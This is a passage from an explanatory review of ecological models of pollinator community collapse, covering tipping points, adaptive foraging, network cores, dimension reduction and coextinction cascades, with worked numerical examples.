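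Effort shifts over time according to

dαᵢₖ/dt = (1 − ν)αᵢₖ(βᵢₖφᵢ − Σⱼ αⱼₖβⱼₖφⱼ) + ν(1/nₖ − αᵢₖ),

where nₖ is the number of plants that pollinator k visits. The first part moves effort towards plants that yield more than the pollinator's current average. The second pulls it back towards an equal split. The parameter ν sets the balance between them: at ν = 1 pollinators do not adjust, and at ν = 0 they follow the best returns completely. Suppose that a pollinator visits two plants with fixed returns βφ of 2 and 1. It ends up spending all its effort on the better plant if ν = 0, and 60 percent of it if ν = 0.7, the value that Terpstra and colleagues mostly used.

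The simulations used networks of 15 plants and 35 pollinators and slowly raised d_A. Without competition for food or adaptive foraging, the pollinators collapsed and recovered abruptly, as Lever and colleagues had found. Competition alone almost eliminated the hysteresis. Adding adaptive foraging brought some of it back, but both collapse and recovery became less abrupt. Pollinators died out singly or in small groups, usually specialists first, and some generalists became more common for a while because they had fewer competitors. When competition was strong enough, hysteresis disappeared even with adaptive foraging.

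So in this model adaptive foraging spreads the extinctions out, but competition for food is what removes the tipping point. The table illustrates why, using the mixed pair from the two-species model, a pollinator whose growth rate alone is −0.3 and a plant whose growth rate alone is +0.1, with competition for food added in the form that Terpstra and colleagues use. The figures are calculated from the equations with h = 0.1, as before.

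| Competition for food, q | Pollinator collapses at | Abundance just before collapse | Pollinator recovers at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | γ = 1.24 | 0.8 | γ = 3.09 |
| 0.2 | γ = 1.18 | 0.33 | γ = 1.29 |
| 0.5 | no collapse | – | – |

At q = 0.2 the pollinator still collapses, to about 0.01, but the gap between the collapse and recovery points has almost closed. At q = 0.5 it declines smoothly, from 1.0 at γ = 1.35 to 0.5 at γ = 1.05 and 0.1 at γ = 0.65. As pollinators become rare, each survivor finds more food because fewer others visit the same plants. This gain offsets the loss from the plant's decline.

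The offset works only if some plants remain. When the plant is obligate too, it dies out once pollinators are very rare, and the last pollinators have nothing to eat. Extinction then remains a stable state no matter how strongly pollinators compete for food. Adjustment can therefore remove a tipping point if the survivors on one side gain a resource that persists without them, but it can only postpone the collapse if that resource depends on them.

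Adaptive foraging can also cause extinctions. When pollinators followed the best returns closely, they crowded onto a few abundant plants. The neglected plants died out, followed by the specialist pollinators that needed them. If there was also no competition for food, few networks could keep all 50 species even before d_A began to rise. *Niche theory for mutualism* (2020) describes the opposite effect, in which generalist pollinators move to specialist plants because these have more nectar left. This reduces demand on the plants that specialist pollinators depend on and brings more visits to specialist plants, so more plant and pollinator species survive. Which effect prevails depends largely on whether popular flowers run out of food, which leads pollinators to spread their visits across the community instead of concentrating them.

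Terpstra and colleagues suggest that staggered extinctions could explain why nobody has directly observed the collapse of a whole pollinator community. They acknowledge that we would also expect no such observations if collapses were sudden but rare.

### Plants that survive in patches

The spatial distribution of plants can also delay a collapse. In dry regions, vegetation often forms regular patches separated by bare ground, because roots compete for water over longer distances than seeds travel. *Self-organized vegetation patterns promote persistence of plant-pollinator mutualisms under environmental stress* (Bongestab, Pinto-Ramos and Martinez-Garcia, 2025) models one plant and one pollinator in such a landscape. The plant cannot reproduce without the pollinator, but in the main case the pollinator can survive without the plant.

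If both species are spread evenly, the plant dies out when the mutualistic strength m falls below

m_c = 2 + c − b + 2√((1 − b)(1 + c)),

where c is the strength of competition between plants and b is the abundance that the pollinator reaches alone. (Bongestab and colleagues measure m in different units from γ, so the values are not comparable.) The formula applies when b is no greater than 1. Above that, pollinators are always common enough to keep the plant alive and there is no tipping point.

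With c = 5 and b = 0.5, the threshold for even cover is 9.96. When Bongestab and colleagues reduced m gradually, the even cover became unstable at 13.5 and broke up into patches. The patches survived at m = 6, about 40 percent below the threshold. Pollinators gather where plants are dense, so a patch can keep enough of both species to sustain the partnership even though the landscape average would be too low. However, patchy vegetation has a lower total abundance than even cover, and the patches shrink as m falls further.

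Eventually the patches also fail, and the plant abruptly disappears everywhere, leaving only the pollinator, or neither species if the pollinator cannot live alone. Patches delay the tipping point because they keep local density high enough to preserve the feedback between plant and pollinator, but they do not remove it because the last plants still cannot reproduce alone. The model has only two species and one spatial dimension, and its benefits do not saturate, so the size of the delay in a real dryland could be quite different.

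### How fast conditions change

Populations need time to adjust to new conditions and to recover from disturbances. If conditions change too fast for them to keep pace, a community can collapse at a level of pressure it could have survived had the change been slower. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping.

Suppose, for example, a drought cuts both species in the obligate pair from the two-species model to an abundance of 0.5 while γ is 3. The survival threshold at this γ is 0.16, so they begin to recover. If γ immediately drops to 1.5, the threshold rises to 0.97 and the pair dies out, although an undisturbed pair would survive at γ = 1.5. If γ stays at 3 for one more unit of time before dropping, both species grow past 0.97 and survive.

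Terpstra and colleagues tested this in their networks by starting every species at an abundance of 0.1 and raising d_A at different speeds. They stopped each increase at a fraction of the level that causes collapse when d_A rises slowly. Without adaptive foraging, a fast increase destroyed most communities once it reached about 70 to 80 percent of that level. With adaptive foraging and some competition for food, a few communities collapsed at only 50 percent, and others lost some of their species at even lower levels. Adaptive foraging thus made the losses more gradual but made disturbed communities more sensitive to rapid change. Communities that started at high abundance did not collapse early at any speed. This kind of tipping requires a second stable state, so it cannot occur where competition for food has removed that state.

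Panahi, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks*, estimated how the risk depends on speed in ten recorded networks. For each network they selected 100,000 random starting abundances from which all species would survive if conditions stayed constant. They then raised pollinator mortality at a steady rate across a range in which survival and collapse were both possible, and counted how many of the communities collapsed. The probability of collapse closely followed a formula that one can write as

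p = p₀e^(−sT),

where T is the time that the change takes, p₀ is the probability of collapse if it happens instantly, and s is a constant fitted to each network.

Slowing the change can substantially reduce the risk of collapse, according to the formula of Panahi and colleagues, although they conclude that it may not help unless the rate of change falls practically to zero. In the Tenerife network described earlier, p₀ is 0.36 and s is 0.19. If mortality rises over 3 units of time, about 20 percent of the disturbed communities collapse. Over 10 units the figure is 5 percent, and over 30 units it is about 0.1 percent. For scale, a plant population growing at the model's basic rate of 0.3 doubles in 2.3 units. Other networks need longer. In a network from Greenland, s is only 0.05, so the change would have to take nearly four times as long to reduce the risk by the same proportion.

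## How the division of benefits changes the outcome

The simulations of sudden collapse and the evidence for gradual loss differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Dakos and Bascompte (2014), in *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset of collapse*, changed only the model's assumption about how much a species gains from each partner when it has many. This turned the first extinction from abrupt to gradual in most of their networks.

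### Specialists, generalists and the trade-off exponent

Like Lever and colleagues, Dakos and Bascompte calculated the strength of each partnership as γ₀/k^δ, but they varied the trade-off exponent δ instead of keeping it at 0.5. The table compares a specialist with one partner and a generalist with ten, assuming all partners are equally common. Benefits are in multiples of γ₀, before saturation.

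| Trade-off exponent δ | Specialist: total benefit | Generalist: benefit from each partner | Generalist: total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A bee that splits a fixed amount of foraging time among its plants would have a δ near 1, because each new plant takes time from the others. A plant would have a δ near 0 if every new pollinator species added visits as useful as those the plant already received.

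### Falling benefits in 79 networks

Dakos and Bascompte simulated 79 recorded networks of plants with pollinators or seed dispersers, each with more than 20 species. They made every species obligate, with a growth rate between −0.5 and −0.1 when alone, and set the saturation parameter h to 0.1. Species within each group competed weakly. They started γ₀ at eight times the level at which mutual benefits begin to outweigh competition, then lowered it to zero in 200 equal steps, letting the populations settle after each one. Lowering γ₀ tests the effect of declining benefit more directly than Lever and colleagues' method of raising pollinator mortality.

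With δ = 1, the first extinction was abrupt in all 79 networks. With δ = 0, it was abrupt in only 21.

A simplified case shows why δ = 1 has this effect. Suppose all species have the same growth rate and compete only within their own species. If all have the same abundance x, a species with k partners receives k × (γ₀/k) × x, which equals γ₀x for any k. Every species therefore satisfies the equation for the obligate pair, and neither the number of species nor the network's structure has any effect. With the earlier values of a = 0.3 and h = 0.1, the entire community collapses at γ₀ = 1.463, from an abundance of 1.43.

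With δ = 0, degree matters a great deal. Imagine 19 plants and 19 pollinators that all interact with one another, and give each of these 38 generalists one additional partner that depends on it alone. The network then has 38 generalists with degree 20 and 38 specialists with degree 1. The same equations give these abundances as γ₀ falls:

| Basic strength γ₀ | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
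| 0.200 | 6.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.150 | 6.03 | 0.53 |
| 0.100 | 4.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.091 | 3.40 | 0 |
| 0.080 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 0.077 | 1.43, then 0 | 0 |

The specialists decline smoothly to zero. Each depends on a generalist that has 19 other partners and is barely affected by the specialist's decline, so there is almost no feedback between the two. The obligate species whose partner stayed at a constant abundance also died out gradually.

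The generalists still collapse abruptly. Like the obligate pair, a community of obligate species cannot persist at very low abundance. The last species to disappear must therefore fall from a substantial abundance, whatever the value of δ. The value of δ affects how many species disappear gradually first. Dakos and Bascompte classified only the first extinction in each network, so the result for δ = 0 supports gradual loss less strongly than it first appears to.

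### How firm the count is

The focus on the first extinction also qualifies the result for δ = 1. The collapse began abruptly, but the remaining species disappeared in stages as γ₀ fell further, some together and others alone. The simplified case has no such stages because its species are identical, whereas those modelled by Dakos and Bascompte differed in growth rate and competition.

The definition of "abrupt" was also somewhat arbitrary. Dakos and Bascompte divided the drop in abundance at the first extinction by the size of the step in γ₀, and called the extinction abrupt if the result was above 15. For the obligate pair, mutual benefit outweighs competition above γ = 1, so the simulation would start at γ = 8 and each step would be 0.04. A drop of more than 0.6 in one step would then count as abrupt, and the pair's fall from 1.43 is well over that. But the step size depends on the starting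 value of γ₀, which differs between networks, so the same drop can count as abrupt in one network and gradual in another. In the 76-species example, the specialists' smooth decline has a slope of about 10, not far below the cutoff, only because the decline happens at small values of γ₀.

A more serious problem is that the figure of 79 out of 79 partly results from selection. In ten networks, the first extinction was not abrupt with the initial growth and competition rates, so Dakos and Bascompte drew new rates until it was, which took 3.6 attempts on average. Without this resampling, the count would have been 69 out of 79, or 87 percent. They reused the selected parameters for the runs with δ = 0. It is therefore fairer to compare 69 with 21, which is still a large difference.

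Dakos and Bascompte also state that these tipping points come without any substantial prior loss of biomass. The obligate pair, however, loses more than 80 percent of its abundance as the benefit shrinks, falling from 8.4 at γ = 8 to 1.43 before it collapses, although the decline may look modest just before the collapse.

### An earlier study with different growth rates

Dakos and Bascompte contrast their results with an earlier study they co-authored, *Estimating the tolerance of species to the effects of global environmental change* (Saavedra, Rohr and colleagues, 2013). In that study, Saavedra and colleagues lowered γ₀ to zero in 59 networks with δ set to 0, 0.5 or 2. They measured how much loss of mutualistic strength each species could tolerate before it died out, and compared species to find which tolerated the most. Dakos and Bascompte describe the path to extinction in that study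 as gradual, but Saavedra and colleagues did not classify extinctions as gradual or abrupt.

When benefits declined, generalists tolerated a great deal of loss at δ = 0.5 and δ = 2, but they were the least tolerant at δ = 0. Dakos and Bascompte instead expect specialists to disappear first at δ = 0, as in the 76-species example.

The two studies probably differ because they chose growth rates differently. Dakos and Bascompte drew them at random, regardless of degree. Saavedra and colleagues set starting abundances in proportion to degree, then calculated the growth rates that would keep species at those abundances. At δ = 0 a generalist receives a very large benefit, so its own growth rate must be low to keep it at its assigned abundance. It therefore depends heavily on its partners and suffers most when the benefit shrinks. This procedure also does not require growth rates to be negative,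 so species need not be obligate mutualists. The contrast between the two studies therefore cannot be due to δ alone.

Saavedra and colleagues also found that the species that contributed most to nestedness were the least tolerant of declining benefits at all three values of δ. At δ = 0 and δ = 0.5, a species' contribution to nestedness predicted its tolerance better than its number of partners did. When benefits grew instead, the strongest contributors were among the most tolerant. A list of species vulnerable to one kind of environmental change could therefore be wrong for another.

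### The core that fails last

In the 76-species example, the densely connected generalists determine when the community finally collapses. Morone, Del Ferraro and Makse (2018) turn this idea into a formula in *The k-core as a predictor of structural collapse in mutualistic ecosystems*. The k-core of a network is what remains after removing species with fewer than k partners until every remaining species has at least k.

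In the earlier matrix of four plants and four pollinators, plant 4 and pollinator D have one partner each. Removing them leaves the 2-core, because the other six species still have at least two partners each. Finding the 3-core means also removing plant 3 and pollinator C, which have only two partners each. That leaves plants 1 and 2 and pollinators A and B with two partners each, so they are removed too. The network therefore has no 3-core, and its maximum core number, k_max, is 2.

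Morone and colleagues assume that all partnerships are equally strong, which corresponds to δ = 0, and that species compete only with their own kind. They also replace the smooth benefit curve with a switch: a partner provides its full benefit if its own support exceeds a threshold K, and nothing if it does not. The threshold is

K = αs(b + d)/(b − d)²,

where b is the greatest benefit a species can receive, α is the partner abundance that provides half of it, d is the death rate and s is the strength of crowding. As benefits decline, K rises. Species with fewer than K partners stop contributing, which can leave their partners with too little support to contribute, and so on. This is the same procedure as finding a k-core, so the whole community collapses when K exceeds k_max.

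In the symbols used for the obligate pair, the threshold becomes

K = (1 + ah)/(γ₀(1 − ah)²).

With a = 0.3 and h = 0.1, K is 1.095/γ₀. In the eight-species community, K passes 1 when γ₀ falls to 1.095. Plant 4 and pollinator D then stop contributing, but they survive because their partners belong to the core. Morone and colleagues call such species commensalists because they benefit without giving anything back. K passes 2 when γ₀ falls to 0.547, and the formula predicts that all eight species then die out. A species whose only partner lies outside the core would disappear earlier, as one does in Morone and colleagues' nine-species example.

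They tested the formula on a network from the Chilean Andes with 87 plants, 99 animals and a k_max of 4. For death rates between 0.1 and 0.3, which they consider realistic, the simulated network collapsed at a K within 12.5 percent of the predicted value, even when the strengths of individual partnerships varied widely. Across a set of recorded networks with more realistic interaction strengths, k_max accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the collapse point, connectance for 56 percent and nestedness for only 1 percent. The low figure for nestedness is surprising because Lever and colleagues found that nested communities last longer. The results may differ partly because Lever and colleagues compared networks with equal connectance, whereas recorded networks differ in many respects.

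The formula's on-off switch limits how well it can describe gradual loss, because it makes average abundance fall in steps as K passes 1, 2 and 3. When Morone and colleagues solved the original equations with the smooth benefit curve, only the final drop remained, so the intermediate steps are a product of the approximation.

Core position is also a poor guide to which specialists are in most danger, because every species with one partner is in the outermost layer by definition. Halekotte, Vanselow and Feudel (2024), in *Keep the bees off the trees*, simulated random losses of abundance in 11 plant–pollinator networks and ranked pollinators by how often they went extinct. A pollinator's own layer predicted its rank about as well as its number of partners did. The sum of its partners' layers predicted it considerably better, since a specialist is safer with a partner in the core than with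 one at the edge.

### Reducing a network to two equations

Another way to locate the threshold is to replace the network with an average plant and an average pollinator, as Jiang and colleagues (2018) did for 59 recorded networks in *Predicting tipping points in mutualistic networks through dimension reduction*. The resulting two equations have the same form as those of Lever and colleagues for a single plant and a single pollinator, with averages in place of the individual parameters. The mutualistic strength becomes ⟨γ⟩, an average of the total strength that each species receives from its partners. Solving the two equations can give both the stable and the unstable states, which are hard to find in a model with a hundred equations.

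The method depends on how one calculates ⟨γ⟩. A plain average counts specialists and generalists equally, although generalists take part in more of the feedback that keeps the community alive. Jiang and colleagues found that they had to weight the averages because real networks are not random enough for a plain average to work. In *Predicting tipping points in complex environmental systems*, a commentary on the study, Moore (2018) reports that the reduced model matched the full model's tipping point in all cases, though how accurately depended on the averaging method.

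This agreement is between two models, so it does not show that either one predicts the collapse of a real community. The tests also removed pollinators or raised their death rate rather than lowering γ₀ itself. Moore cautions against concluding that every system can be reduced to two dimensions.

### How far the shortcuts can miss

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorous Criteria for the Collapse of Nonlinear Cooperative Networks*, proved limits within which the threshold must lie, without approximating the benefit curve. They compare the real network with two imaginary ones in which all species have the same number of partners. One is certain to be more fragile than the real network and the other more robust. For obligate species with equal partnerships and no competition between species, the result in the symbols used here is

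γc/ρ ≤ critical γ₀ ≤ γc/k_max.

Here γc is the critical strength for the obligate pair, which is 1.463 in the running example, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of partnerships. (If each species repeatedly passed its support to all its partners, the total support would eventually grow by a factor of ρ each round.) At least part of the community survives above the upper limit, and every species dies out below the lower limit.

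The next table compares the methods for the eight-species community and the 76-species example, both with δ = 0. The figures follow from the equations, with a = 0.3 and h = 0.1 as before.

| Method | Eight species: final collapse at γ₀ | 76 species: final collapse at γ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Full equations | 0.514 | 0.077 |
| Limits from Wu and colleagues | 0.508 to 0.732 | 0.0768 to 0.0770 |
| k-core formula | 0.547 | 0.058 |
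| Two equations, plain average | 0.585 | 0.139 |
| Two equations, weighted by degree | 0.488 | 0.077 |

The k-core formula predicts collapse slightly too early for the small network and much too late for the large one. Weighting by degree works very well for the large network, but for the small one it puts the collapse point below the proven lower limit, so it predicts survival at strengths where every species must already be extinct. Only the full equations show that half the species in the large network have died out by γ₀ = 0.091.

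Wu and colleagues found similar errors in 50 real pollination networks. The k-core formula overestimated the risk of collapse when death rates were low and underestimated it when they were high. Gao, Barzel and Barabási's earlier single-equation reduction often predicted survival where collapse was certain. Wu and colleagues did not test Jiang and colleagues' two-equation version, so their results do not show how often it makes the same mistake.

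Large hubs cause much of the single-equation reduction's error. *From spherical chicken to the tipping points of a complex network* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a star, a network in which one species is the only partner of all the others. For a plant with 100 pollinators, the reduction treats each species as if it had 50.5 partners, while ρ is only 10. It therefore predicts a critical γ₀ about a fifth of the lowest value at which any species could survive.

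Even an accurate threshold for total collapse does not show whether some species are lost earlier. *Extinction Chains Reveal Intermediate Phases Between the Safety and Collapse* criticises methods that assume all species face a similar threat and survive or die together, and develops a reduction that predicts a tipping point for each species. The threshold for total collapse differs most from these individual tipping points when δ is low. At δ = 1, identical species all receive the same total benefit, so none is lost before the others, and both averages and both proven limits give 1.463 for any network.

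Some species may also have little effect on the tipping point. *The Identification of Patterns in the Relation Between Biodiversity and Mutualistic Ecosystem* removes species one at a time from each of 24 networks. In some networks, removing certain species left the tipping point unchanged, as the k-core argument would suggest for species outside the core. In other networks, every removal shifted it.

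### What one would have to measure

The value of δ in real communities is uncertain. Dakos and Bascompte justify δ = 1 with general ecological arguments, and Saavedra and colleagues tried three values instead of estimating one. Estimating δ would require measuring how much each partner adds to a species' growth, for example through the seeds a plant sets after visits by a particular insect, and comparing species with few and many partners. δ is about 1 if species with ten partners gain a tenth as much from each as species with one partner do, and about 0.5 if they gain about a third as much. Plants and pollinators could have different values, and counts of visits alone would not be enough to estimate either.

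The number of partners is uncertain. Morone and colleagues point out that surveys usually miss part of a community and rarely include beetles, which do a good deal of pollination. A rare species with several partners can look like a specialist if observers see it only once. Unrecorded partnerships would distort the estimate of δ and could make the core look smaller than it is.

Researchers would also need to know each species' growth rate without its partners, and whether that rate varies with degree. The disagreement about which species die first at δ = 0 probably depends on how the two are related. The sign of the growth rate matters even more, because the argument that the last species must collapse abruptly applies only if all of them are obligate mutualists. To estimate the rate for plants, researchers can cover flowers to keep insects out and track how many seedlings replace the adults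 that die. Morone and colleagues note that plants are rarely obligate mutualists, since many have other ways to reproduce. Real communities are therefore more likely to resemble the mixed pair, which can collapse abruptly or gradually.

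## How one extinction leads to others

How far the effects of one extinction spread, and whether a community fails gradually, also depend on what its species need from their partners. Some species can survive with one partner, others need most of their partners, and many pollinators need plants in flower throughout their active life.

*Species Coextinctions and the Biodiversity Crisis* (Koh, Dunn and colleagues, 2004) defines coextinction as the loss of one species upon the loss of another. It examines species that depend on a host, such as parasites, fig wasps and butterflies, and estimates that about 6,300 of them would probably disappear if their endangered hosts did. In a mutualistic network, partners depend on each other, so one coextinction can cause more, resulting in a coextinction cascade.

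### Three rules on a network of six species

Here is an invented community in which all three pollinators are active in both spring and summer:

| | Flowers in | Pollinator A | Pollinator B | Pollinator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | spring | ● | ● | |
| Plant 2 | spring | | | ● |
| Plant 3 | summer | ● | ● | ● |

Suppose plant 1 dies out. If each species needs only one living partner, no others die, because pollinators A and B still have plant 3. If every species needs more than half of its original partners, A and B die, since each has lost one of two. Plant 3 then dies too, having lost two of its three pollinators, followed by pollinator C and plant 2. If pollinators need a plant in each season while plants need only one pollinator, A and B starve in spring, but no other species die, because pollinator C keeps plants 2 and 3 alive.

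The next table gives the number of survivors, out of the five other species, for each possible first extinction.

| First extinction | One living partner is enough | More than half of partners needed | Pollinators need a plant in each season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Plant 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Plant 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pollinator A or B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Pollinator C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the one-partner rule, which Memmott and colleagues used in their deletion study, a species goes extinct only when it has no living partners. Its extinction therefore cannot cause others, so in any network each loss can spread by one step at most.

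In *Effects of model choice, network structure, and interaction strengths on knockout extinction*, Bane, Pocock and James (2018) report that cascades become more likely when species die after losing a smaller share of their partners. They compared several extinction rules on six recorded networks, including one from Bristol with 25 plants and 79 pollinators. They measured robustness as the average share of pollinators surviving as the plants disappear. When species died after losing half their partners, the Bristol network's median robustness was 0.47 if only pollinators could die in response, and 0.51 if plants could too. It fell to 0.34 if extinction spread between plants that shared pollinators, as a disease might.

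Letting losses pass back to the plants raised robustness, which seems odd. This happened because the cascades mostly removed plants with few visitors, and the measure counts the plants lost, not the separate shocks needed to remove them. A community can therefore score well even though a single shock destroys a large part of it.

### Chance and dependence

A fixed threshold treats all partners and all species alike. Vieira and Almeida-Neto (2015), in *A simple stochastic model for complex coextinctions in mutualistic networks*, replaced it with a probability. When species j dies out, its partner i follows with probability

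Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢdᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ/Σₖvᵢₖ.

Here vᵢⱼ is the number of recorded visits between species i and j, and the sum covers all the partners that i had just before j went extinct. The share dᵢⱼ is therefore the fraction of i's interactions that it lost with j. Rᵢ is i's dependence on the mutualism as a whole, from 0 for a species that can survive without it to 1 for an obligate mutualist.

A simulation runs as follows:

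1. Remove one species.
2. Calculate the probability of extinction for each of its partners.
3. Decide each partner's fate with a weighted coin toss.
4. Treat every species that has just died as a new loss and return to step 2. Stop when a round brings no further deaths.

Losses can thus pass from pollinators to plants and back. For example, an obligate plant might receive 50, 30 and 20 percent of its visits from three pollinators. If the first pollinator dies out, the plant has a 50 percent chance of dying out too. If the plant survives, the second pollinator now accounts for 30 of the remaining 50 visits, so its loss would give the plant a 60 percent chance of dying out. The plant's chance of surviving both losses is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, which equals the share of its original visits that came from the remaining pollinator. This equality holds for any obligate species, however its visits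 are divided.

Vieira and Almeida-Neto found that, compared with this model, the one-partner rule can miss the extinction of obligate species that still have partners and can wrongly predict the extinction of species that could survive without any.

### Why extra partners can spread extinction

Vieira and Almeida-Neto also found that cascades are more likely in highly connected networks, whereas under the one-partner rule more connections make a network safer. A simplified case shows how more connections can make cascades more likely. Suppose there are as many plants as pollinators, every species has k equally important partners, and the network is so large that a cascade rarely reaches the same species twice.

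When one species dies out, each of its k partners follows with probability R/k. On average R species follow, whatever the value of k. The number of partners matters in the next round. A species that has just died through coextinction leaves k − 1 living partners, each of which dies with probability R/k, so it causes R(k − 1)/k further extinctions on average. Adding up all the rounds gives an average total of

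R/(1 − R(k − 1)/k).

| Partners per species, k | Average coextinctions, R = 1 | Average coextinctions, R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 |

If each species has only one partner, an obligate pair dies out together and the cascade ends, because no other species depended on either. When each has ten partners, every coextinction puts nine more species at risk, and an average of ten species follow the first to extinction. In about 35 percent of these cases no partner follows the first species, but a few cascades are very long. Halving the dependence between partners cuts the average from 10 to 0.91 and makes the number of partners matter much less.

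Extra partners are dangerous in this model because losing any one of them can drive a species extinct before the others make up for the loss. In *A novel coextinction model considering compensation and new interactions in ecological networks*, Baumgartner, Almeida-Neto and Gomes (2020) let species respond to losses by interacting more with their remaining partners or by finding new ones similar to those they had lost. Highly connected networks then had fewer extinctions and were less likely to have cascades, the reverse of the 2015 result, while highly nested networks were more likely to have cascades. Whether connections protect a community therefore depends on how well and how quickly species can make up for lost partners.

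### Plants with measured dependence

Dependence is hard to measure, and most simulations simply assume a value for it. Traveset, Tur and Eguíluz (2017), in *Plant survival and keystone pollinator species in stochastic coextinction models*, measured it for 27 plant species in a dune marshland on Mallorca and 11 in mountain shrubland on the same island. They left some flowers open and covered others with fine mesh, which kept insects out but let pollen through. Dependence is then

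1 − (seeds per covered flower)/(seeds per open flower).

A plant that sets ten seeds per open flower and four per covered flower has a dependence of 0.6. Average dependence was 0.59 in the marshland and 0.71 in the mountains.

Traveset and colleagues then removed pollinator species one at a time, in 10,000 sequences for each of three orders of removal. Plant species went extinct according to the stochastic rule. Pollinators went extinct only when they had lost all their plants, because no one had measured how much they depended on flowers. This kept the cascades short, since a pollinator lost this way had no remaining plants that its extinction could affect.

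In both communities, plants were less robust than under the one-partner rule. When half the pollinators had disappeared in random order, about 60 percent of the plants survived, compared with 40 percent when the model treated every plant as fully dependent on pollinators. After all the pollinators had disappeared, 29 percent of the marshland plants and 14 percent of the mountain plants remained, whereas the one-partner rule would have left none.

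How evenly a plant's visits were divided among its pollinators made almost no difference. This follows from the formula, at least for obligate plants, because if half the pollinators vanish at random, half of a plant's visits remain on average, however they were divided. The order of loss matters more. When the pollinators with the most partners were removed first, the first 5 percent of removals halved the survival probability of about 18 percent of the plants. The loss of the honeybee alone led to the extinction of an average of 1.35 plant species in the marshland and 0.88 in the mountains, although it made only about 11 and 18 percent of the visits.

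Plants with more pollinators were also more likely to go extinct. Traveset and colleagues write that such plants "play the extinction lottery more times". This is partly a peculiarity of the model. A plant with a dependence of 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of outliving all its pollinators if it has one, but only an 18 percent chance if it has ten equally important ones. In both cases it ends up with no pollinators and half its seeds, and there is no obvious biological reason why the same loss should be deadlier when it is spread over ten pollinators. The model may therefore exaggerate the danger to generalists that are only partly dependent on pollinators.

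### Do dependent species have more partners?

Traveset and colleagues warn that a community would be especially prone to rapid cascades if its most dependent species were also its best connected. Fricke, Tewksbury and colleagues found this pattern in seed dispersal but concluded that it protects communities (*Mutualistic strategies minimize coextinction in plant–disperser networks*, 2017).

In 29 networks from around the world, birds and mammals that ate the fruit of more plant species also had more fruit in their diet. In the Mariana Islands, Fricke and colleagues watched six tree species for an average of 220 hours each and tested how much their seeds and seedlings benefited from dispersal. Tree species with more dispersers benefited more. Because species that depend more on mutualism tend to have more partners, a species that loses one tends to have either other partners or other ways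 to live.

They then applied the stochastic model to 11 of the networks, starting each run with one random extinction. Coextinctions were 88 percent rarer with the observed link between partners and dependence than if every species was obligate. The arrangement of partnerships mattered far less. The real networks had 17 percent fewer coextinctions than randomised ones if all species were obligate, but only 3.6 percent fewer with the observed dependence. The simulations applied the pattern found in animals' diets to plants as well, which is a weakness.

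The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they look at different stages of decline. Losing one species at random usually does little harm when the species with few partners can survive without them. If losses continue, the well-connected species, which depend most on mutualism, eventually run out of spare partners. Fricke and colleagues therefore suggest that a tipping point may come after the network has tolerated damage well for a long time.

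### Cattle, flies and the length of cascades

Habitat disturbance can change both the network and how much its species depend on mutualism. In *Network size, structure and mutualism dependence affect the propensity for plant–pollinator extinction cascades*, Vanbergen, Woodcock and colleagues (2017) compared nine birch woods in Aberdeenshire. Cattle had grazed five for an average of 33 years, and the other four had been free of livestock for at least 70. The grazed woods had more plant and insect species but lower connectance.

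Vanbergen and colleagues removed a random plant from each network and ran the stochastic model 10,000 times. They first treated every species as fully dependent, then gave each one a dependence of 0, 0.5 or 1 based on its way of life. For example, a plant that reproduces only by seed scored 1, and a fly that also eats dung or other insects scored 0.5. They measured a cascade by its number of rounds, counting the initial loss as the first.

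In grazed woods the loss of a plant was less likely to cause any insect extinction, but long cascades were more common. Vanbergen and colleagues attribute the lower risk to low connectance, since each plant's loss puts fewer insects at risk. Long cascades were probably more common only because the networks were larger. A larger network has more chances for an extinction in each round, so at least one species is more likely to die out and keep the cascade going.

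To separate these effects, Vanbergen and colleagues compared each network with 10,000 randomised versions of the same size and connectance. In this comparison, grazed woods no longer had an advantage at the start of a cascade. When all species were treated as fully dependent, grazed woods had more cascades of at least three rounds than expected for their size. When the dependence scores were used instead, grazed woods were unusually resistant to cascades of five rounds or more, probably because grazing had increased the number of fly species, many of which have other sources of food. The sample of nine woods is small, and they call their dependence scores somewhat arbitrary, but the comparison shows that these scores can change which communities look fragile.

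### A plant in flower at every step

The stochastic model adds up a species' partners over the whole season, so a bee with ten plants in May and none in June looks as secure as one with five in each month. Clegg and Gross instead divide the season into steps. Each plant flowers for one step and needs at least one viable pollinator, while each pollinator is active for several steps and needs at least one viable plant in each.

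Here, a species is considered viable only if it can re-establish itself after a local extinction. A plant and a bee that depend only on each other are not viable, because once either is gone, the other cannot bring it back. The model therefore describes the part of a community that can restore itself, and does not predict how long other species might survive.

Suppose that every pollinator is active for exactly T steps and that species have an average of z random partners per step. Let q be the share of plants that are viable and b the share of pollinators. A plant then has zb viable pollinators on average, and with random partnerships the chance that it has none is e^(−zb). A pollinator lacks food in a given step with probability e^(−zq), and it must avoid this T times in a row. In a large network, Clegg and Gross's equations therefore reduce to

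q = 1 − e^(−zb) and b = (1 − e^(−zq))^T.

The figures below are worked from the paper's equations for this special case; the paper itself does not report them.

| Partners per step, z | T = 1: viable plants and pollinators | T = 2: viable plants | T = 2: viable pollinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| 2 | 80% | 66% | 53% |
| 1.9 | 77% | 55% | 42% |
| 1.857 | 75% | 42%, then 0 | 29%, then 0 |
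| 1.5 | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If pollinators are active for one step, diversity shrinks continuously as z falls and reaches zero at z = 1. If they are active for two steps, diversity drops abruptly to zero near z = 1.86, with about 42 percent of plants and 29 percent of pollinators remaining just before the drop. With three steps, the drop comes earlier, at about z = 2.24, from 55 percent of plants and 35 percent of pollinators.

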